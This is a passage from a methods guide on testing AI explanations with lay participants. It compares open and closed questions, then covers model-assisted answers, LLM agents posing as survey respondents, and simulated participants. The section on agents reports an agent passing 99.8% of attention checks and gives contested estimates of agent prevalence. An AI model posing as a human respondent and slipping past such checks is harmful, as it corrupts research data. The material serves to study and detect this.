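As with the decision lists, wrong answers were more informative when participants produced them than when they chose them from a list. Barnaby and colleagues analysed only the mistakes in the outputs that students produced, partly because a wrong choice doesn't show the reasoning behind it. One student, for instance, left out an item that had no identification number, although the correct output kept the item with an empty value. This suggests that either the student misunderstood the program or its description was incomplete, and the researchers can correct both problems.

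### What people leave out

Open-ended answers can also mislead, because people leave things out. A participant who writes "too much debt" may have seen that the applicant's income counted in her favour but thought it too obvious to mention. A coder can't tell this person from one who looked only at the longest bar on the chart. In Schuman and Presser's experiment, some of the people who never mentioned promotion may have wanted it but not thought of it when asked.

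How much people say depends partly on how the researcher asks. Kalton and Schuman describe a health study that added instructions to think carefully, comments on how well people were answering, and a signed promise to answer as fully as possible. Together, these increased the number of items in open answers by about a fifth. People had known the extra items but would otherwise have left them out. If only the group with the loan chart received such encouragement, their longer answers could look like better understanding.

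Fluent writers may also score higher on open-ended questions than others who understand just as much. Geer (1988), in *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, tested a related worry about political surveys. Almost everyone answered the open questions, and the few who didn't seemed uninterested in the particular question rather than unable to answer such questions in general. This is reassuring about blank answers but less so about short ones, because a crowd worker writing in a second language might answer every question and still leave out a point that was hard to express. Fluency is an even weaker sign of understanding when participants have a language model write their answers.

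Multiple-choice questions still favor people who are skilled with language, because participants have to read the options. The four changes in the hard loan question take some effort to tell apart. But everyone reads the same words, and nobody loses marks for failing to mention something.

### Combining the two formats

Schuman and Presser, quoted by Rosenfeld Media, recommended that researchers compare open and closed versions when they begin to develop a new question. Although their results did not strongly favour open questions, they thought dropping them entirely would be "a serious mistake".

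Researchers most often combine the two formats by running an open-ended pilot study and using its answers as the options in a larger multiple-choice study. For the loan chart, the bank could ask a few dozen people what the refused applicant should change, then turn their most frequent mistakes into wrong options. A larger pilot is more likely to reveal rare mistakes. If 5% of the public hold a particular false belief, a pilot with 20 people has a 64% chance of including at least one person who holds it, and a pilot with 59 people has a 95% chance. Pilot participants should resemble those in the main study, since loan officers would make different mistakes from crowd workers.

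People may not use a box marked "other" even when their preferred answer is missing from the list, because someone who finds a tolerable option has little reason to write a better one. Riveiro and Thill's list included "other information", but the multiple-choice results still did not show the preference that appeared in the written answers.

Researchers can also ask the same person in both formats. The open question should come first, on a page participants can't return to, so that the options don't suggest what to write. Suppose 30% of people write that the applicant must both reduce her debt and raise her income, and 60% then choose that answer from the list. Some of those who got it right only from the list will have guessed, and others will have recognised an answer they couldn't produce. A refused applicant has to work out what to do without a list, so the open-ended score better indicates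 how well the chart would serve her.

Asking for a reason after a closed answer can reveal people who are right for the wrong reason, such as the participants in Baer and colleagues' study who predicted the AI well but described the wrong pattern. However, the instructions must not supply the reasons. Hong and Roth's guidelines for writing justifications included sample reasons, such as that the follow-up question was very similar to the first, so the AI would probably give the same answer. Many participants gave this reason, but the guidelines may have encouraged some of them to reason this way or to say that they had. People may also invent a reason for a guess.

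A team can spend less time coding written answers by giving everyone the closed questions and asking only a random quarter of participants to write answers first. In the bank's study, this would reduce the coding from 20 hours to 5. It would also show whether writing first changes the closed answers, because the other three quarters answer the same questions without writing first.

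## Language models answering in place of lay people

Language models can answer a study's questions in three ways. A participant may ask a model for help with some of the questions. An automated agent may pose as a participant and complete the whole study. Researchers may also openly prompt a model to simulate participants instead of recruiting people.

People who use a language model to help with their answers are easy to confuse with autonomous agents that complete surveys, because both leave model-written text in the data. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reply to Westwood* that research on online surveys often treats the two as one problem, although autonomous agents are much harder to run and call for different countermeasures.

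### Participants who get help from a model

Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) surveyed participants from a popular research platform for *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, and 34% said they had used a language model to help them answer open-ended questions. The researchers also compared model-written answers with human answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT. The models' answers were more alike and more positive, particularly when they described social groups. The difference from human answers may be smaller when participants edit a model's text or use a model only to fix their grammar.

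In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones and privacy in mid-2025. To detect model use, they asked participants whether they had used AI and recorded what they copied and pasted. They flagged people who admitted using AI, who copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted something for every open-ended question. They flagged 4 of 50 people (8%) on Prolific, all of whom had denied using a model, and 41 of 49 (84%) on Mechanical Turk.

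The Prolific sample had only 50 people, so the true rate there could be from about 3% to 19%. The rate on Mechanical Turk may partly reflect organised groups, because 41% of the participants there had closely related internet addresses. Xu and Malkin cite an earlier estimate that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers who summarised texts used a language model. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers reported seeing some produced by a model. The others may have prevented such answers or overlooked them.

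In response to an open-ended question about how drone operators should handle their data, flagged participants wrote a median of 31 words and covered four themes, while the others wrote 12 words and covered one. But 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from Mechanical Turk, compared with 8 of the 153 others, so this is largely a comparison of two platforms.

The extra themes would matter in a test of explanations because coders give credit for them. A participant who pastes the loan chart into a model and asks why the bank refused the applicant will probably get an answer that weighs the applicant's debt against her income. A coder would count that answer as understanding, even if the participant never read the chart.

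This can hide part of an explanation's effect or exaggerate it. Suppose the chart raises the share of correct written answers from 50% to 70% among people who work alone, and 30% of each group use a model:

- If the model is always right, even without the chart, the scores are 65% and 79%, so a gain of 20 points looks like 14.
- If the model is right half the time without the chart and always right with it, the scores are 50% and 79%, so the gain looks like 29.

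Closed questions can show the opposite pattern. Xu and Malkin included a multiple-choice question about a paragraph that participants had just read. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly when the researchers tried them, but only 67% of flagged participants did, compared with 91% of the others. The flagged participants may have used a model for the written answers and clicked through the rest carelessly. If so, the same person could seem to understand an explanation very well in written answers and not at all in multiple-choice ones. A good written answer followed by a wrong multiple-choice answer is therefore a reason to check the pasting records before drawing conclusions about the formats.

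Some countermeasures are easy to apply, but there is little evidence that they work. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 other Prolific participants not to use AI, they flagged none of them, although the drop from four people to none could easily be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked less well. At least 27% of participants there may still have used a model, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question. Discarding the fastest participants would not have helped, because the flagged ones took longer than the others (a median of 10 minutes against 6).

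These problems don't affect studies from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, such as the experiments on fat in food by Buçinca and colleagues. But a team that repeats one of those experiments on Mechanical Turk today may get a different result because the participants answer differently, even if the explanations work as well as before.

### Agents that pose as participants

In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that an automated agent could pass 99.8% of standard attention checks in 6,000 trials. Passing these checks is therefore no longer good evidence that a participant is human. The experiment did not measure how many agents take part in real studies.

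Rothschild and colleagues argue that completing one survey is much easier than operating on a platform unnoticed. Companies such as Prolific follow accounts over time and check people's devices, so an agent would also need a believable history. They also object that Westwood withheld his code, which prevents others from checking his results. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's article rejected their reply.

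Two attempts to count AI agents among survey respondents reached very different results. One of them, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, covered 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and found agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in at most 1% on every other platform. The detected responses looked more like the work of scripted bots than of language models.

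Prolific funded this study and built the detection tool it used, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). In a trial, the tool identified all 125 surveys that agents had completed and cleared all 124 that people had completed. However, the trial included only five agents, one of them Prolific's own. Westwood also points out that outside researchers can't test the tool. If it misses well-disguised agents, the ones it detects will look crude.

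*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports much higher figures. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed its tests for AI, depending on which of seven platforms they came from, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. If real people online failed as often as those in person, and every agent failed, agents would make up about 4% of participants on the best platform and 40% on the worst. The 40% is probably too high, because people who rush through surveys at home or get help from a model may fail more often than people in a room with a researcher.

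Both studies found large differences between platforms, so the choice of platform matters more than any average rate. The figures may also soon be out of date. Andrew Gordon, who led the Prolific study, told Retraction Watch in April 2026 that he wouldn't feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

Agents can answer both open-ended and closed questions. In a closed test, they usually make an explanation look less useful, however accurate they are. Suppose the loan chart raises people's accuracy at predicting the classifier from 60% to 70%, and 16% of each group are agents that ignore the chart. The groups' scores would be 66.4% and 74.8% if the agents are always right, or 58.4% and 66.8% if they guess between two options. Either way, the gain falls from 10 points to 8.4, and the bank would need about 40% more participants to detect it. With 1% agents, the gain would be 9.9 points.

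Ratings and written responses are harder to protect, because a team can't predict which way an agent's answers will lean. Stricter attention checks can make the problem worse by increasing the agents' share of the sample. If 32 of 200 participants are agents and the checks remove 30% of the people but no agents, that share rises from 16% to 21%.

### Rankings by simulated participants

Researchers who openly use simulated participants know which answers came from a model. They avoid recruitment costs and can test many explanations in a day. But they need to know whether the model would choose the same explanation as people.

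Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, argue that a model can rank explanations correctly even if its scores are wrong. For each explanation, they define the model's error as its average score minus the human average. The ranking of two explanations, A and B, is certain to survive if:

| error for A − error for B | < | human score for A − human score for B |

The errors on the two explanations must differ by less than the human scores do. If the errors are equal, they cancel out, and lay raters' generosity can cancel out in the same way.

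Suppose people would give the loan chart an average of 70 out of 100 and the display of similar applicants 62, a gap of 8 points. A model might rate them in any of these ways:

| Model's score for the chart | Model's score for similar applicants | Difference between errors | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (error +10) | 75 (error +13) | 3 | Same as people's |
| 80 (error +10) | 82 (error +20) | 10 | Reversed |
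| 90 (error +20) | 67 (error +5) | 15 | Same as people's |

In the last row, the errors differ by more than 8 points, but the ranking stays the same because the errors favour the chart, which people also prefer. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. It is also hard to apply in advance, because the bank can't calculate the errors until it has asked some people.

Kenny and colleagues tested 14 models on adapted versions of five human studies. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

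| What the explanations were for | What the models did | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading people to see a film | Rated how likely they were to see it | 0.76 |
| Teaching a rule | Predicted outcomes in new cases | 0.71 |
| Helping people decide with an AI | Judged whether someone earned over $50,000 | 0.67 |
| Improving a classifier | Chose its training data | 0.57 |
| Advising refused loan applicants | Rated their willingness to follow a plan | 0.51 |

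The overall average was 0.65, but three of the studies compared only three conditions. Three conditions can be ranked in six ways, and a random ranking has a 50% chance of scoring at least 0.5. Exact matches are more informative. In the teaching study, eight of the 14 models reproduced the human ranking, compared with about two expected by chance. This is fairly good evidence, although related models tend to make similar choices, so the 14 results aren't independent.

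The human rankings were also uncertain. In the teaching study, people who saw counterfactual explanations got 63.6% right, those who saw causal explanations 61.4%, and those who saw neither 59.0%. With gaps this small, a repeat of the study might produce a different order, but Kenny and colleagues treated the published order as exact. Across 26 comparisons, the models agreed with people more often when the human results were further apart (a correlation of 0.54).

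The models and the people did slightly different tasks. In the original teaching study, people learned about blood alcohol, but the models learned an invented rule with unnamed features because they probably already knew the blood alcohol formula. The loan result shows that models were less willing to follow plans that required bigger changes, a pattern that an earlier study had found among Japanese participants, but it does not measure agreement with people's ratings. The 70 people who improved a classifier were healthcare professionals, so that study can't show whether models resemble lay people.

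More capable models were not always better stand-ins for lay people. GPT-5 mini had the highest overall correlation, 0.88. The much newer Claude 4.8 Opus scored 0.61, slightly below the old GPT-4o mini, mainly because it got the ranking wrong in the classifier study.

Asking a model more times doesn't correct its errors, because the disagreement with people that remains after many answers is a bias. Kenny and colleagues found that 100 answers recovered 93% of the pairwise orderings in a model's own full results, and 300 recovered 97%.

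### Simulators that already know the answer

In a simulation task, a language model may ignore the explanation because it can answer without it. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models to predict how text classifiers, such as one that sorts short biographies by profession, would label new texts. The language models received a description of the task and, in most conditions, examples of the classifier's outputs with explanations.

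The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would have scored 50%. But simulators that saw only the task and the names of the classes scored above 70% on several sets of texts. To reach 70%, a simulator that is right whenever the classifier is right must also reproduce 40% of the classifier's mistakes (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). The simulators did this without seeing any of the classifier's outputs, presumably because the same texts mislead both kinds of model. A balanced test therefore still needed a comparison without explanations, as it does with people.

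Explanations then changed few of the predictions. Three of the four simulators improved slightly, and the fourth got worse. In one comparison, two explanations had very different content but the same average score. One linked the class "dentist" to words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", and the other listed only words that counted against it, such as "scholarship" and "professor". Simulators with prior knowledge of dentists don't need either explanation.

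Poché and colleagues leave open the possibility that simulators sometimes use explanations. The gains from explanations were clearest when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. Their simulators were fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and did not reason before answering, so larger models might behave differently.

Hiding the class names created another problem, because an explanation could then help the simulators choose between labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1" just by revealing what the labels meant. The researchers tested an explanation that did only this, for instance by linking "Class_0" to "surgeon". It beat every real explanation method, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

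Lay people can also solve the real task instead, but only when they know the subject. A model knows something about almost every subject, so an explanation that teaches a lay person a lot may add nothing for the model. Kenny and colleagues also found this with biographies, where the models were so accurate without help that explanations had little room to improve their answers. The researchers left that test out of their main results. Their teaching study avoided the problem by using unnamed features and an invented rule, which may be why so many models matched people there.

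### Ratings of explanations

A model can rate explanations differently from people, even though rating involves no task to solve. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) had 14 models and 216 Prolific participants rate explanations of film recommendations from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including persuasiveness and transparency. A language model had written the explanations from different instructions and information.

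| What the writing model received | People's average | Models' average |
|---|---|---|
| Told to write for a lay user and make the system transparent | 3.629 | 3.548 |
| The same, plus the user's viewing history | 3.573 | 3.539 |
| Told to write for a lay user, plus the viewing history | 3.495 | 3.474 |
| Only the viewing history | 3.494 | 3.584 |
| Only the links in the data that led to the film | 3.118 | 2.608 |

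People and language models gave only one of the five versions the same rank, and both placed it last. They ordered seven of the ten possible pairs the same way, but the version the models ranked first came fourth among people.

Kenny and colleagues' condition helps explain both results. People rated their favourite 0.135 above the version with only the viewing history. The models rated the favourite 0.081 lower than people did and the other version 0.090 higher, a difference in error of 0.171, which was enough to reverse the order. They rated the worst version 0.510 lower than people did. The condition holds between this version and people's favourite, because the errors differ by 0.429, less than the 0.511 between people's averages. It fails between the worst version and the other three, but the worst version still came last because the error lowered a rating that was already the lowest.

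The version people liked best came from a model that had no information about what the user had watched or how the recommender worked, so anything it wrote about them was invented. Wardatzky and colleagues conclude that neither people nor models reliably detect such inventions. Both also gave higher ratings to explanations that were longer or harder to read. A model's ratings can therefore match people's because both have the same weaknesses, and a team that wants accurate explanations has to check the facts separately.

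Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-ARENA*, report a stronger correlation, 0.693, between ratings by GPT-5.4 and those by 48 Prolific participants. They asked GPT-5.4 to rate explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, such as clarity and actionability (how far an explanation helps someone take the right next step). They compared only some of these ratings with the participants', covering four written explanations of a model that predicts whether customers will leave a telephone company. This gave 32 pairs of average ratings, one for each quality of each explanation.

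Pooling the qualities makes this correlation hard to interpret. A model and a group of people may both give higher marks for clarity than for actionability and still disagree about every explanation. Suppose they rate explanations A and B as follows:

| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of A | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Clarity of B | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Actionability of A | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Actionability of B | 2.8 | 3.0 |

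People prefer A on both qualities and the model prefers B on both, but the correlation across the four rows is 0.6. In the real data, agreement varied greatly between qualities. GPT-5.4 ranked the four explanations exactly as people did for simplicity (a correlation of 1), but almost in reverse for actionability (−0.894). Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues treat these per-quality figures as exploratory because each rests on only four explanations. Still, a refused loan applicant needs an explanation she can act on, so the bank should not rely on the pooled figure.

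The researchers also told GPT-5.4 to answer as a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user with no technical background. It generally gave the lowest ratings as an end user. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues had expected this, but real beginners have often given higher ratings than experts, as in the study by Chouman and colleagues. The comparison with people can't show whether the model's ratings as an end user match those of real end users, because it averaged the model's ratings over all four roles. Telling a model that it has no technical background may make it act out a stereotype of a confused user.

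### Screening explanations before a human study

The best-supported use of simulated participants is to cut a long list of explanations to a short one for people to test. Kenny and colleagues and Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues both recommend using them to supplement human studies, not replace them. Screening makes sense because the models often recognised clearly bad explanations, and mistakes in choosing among the good ones do little harm if several go on to the human study.

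Suppose the bank has 20 versions of the loan chart, and the models' scores correlate with people's at 0.65. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the version people would like best will be among the models' top five about 75% of the time, and among their top ten more than 90% of the time. Five versions picked at random would include it 25% of the time, and ten would include it 50% of the time. Testing ten versions on people instead of 20 would save $2,460, at the $246 in pay per version from the earlier example of a prediction task with five questions per person. A cautious bank would keep ten versions rather than five, since the correlation for its own charts might be much lower than 0.65.

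The bank should use several models from different companies and look at their rankings separately. If the models disagree about a version, that is a reason to keep it for the human study. The list should also include a version with no explanation and one that only gives away the answer. If the latter ranks first, the test is faulty.

Simulated participants can also help find weak questions. If models answer a quiz question correctly without the chart, some people may be able to as well, and anyone who pastes the question into a chatbot can. The bank could replace that question with one that depends on the weights. The remaining questions may still be unsuitable for lay people, because a model may easily follow wording that confuses them.

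Models' ratings are a poor guide to how many people to recruit because they vary too little. For one group of explanations in the film study, the models' ratings had a standard deviation of 0.55, compared with 1.26 for people's. The number of participants needed rises with the square of the standard deviation, so a team that planned its study from the models' ratings would recruit only about a fifth of the people it needed.

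Simulated participants also cannot replace an open-ended pilot study. Models' answers vary less than people's, so rare mistakes are less likely to appear. For example, a real participant might think that the bank refused the applicant because of her age, but a model that interprets the loan chart correctly is unlikely to give that answer.

Before relying on a model, a team should compare its ranking of a few explanations with the ranking given by people who aren't using models themselves. Suppose people rate one chart 4 points above another, while a model rates it 6 points below. If more than 40% of the supposedly human ratings come from that model, their average will also favour the second chart, and the model will appear to agree with people. Studies from before ChatGPT avoid this problem, but their results may be in a model's training data. Kenny and colleagues asked GPT-4o to recall the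 ratings from the original 2000 film study, and its answers matched the real figures only weakly. Testing a small group of people in person would avoid both risks.
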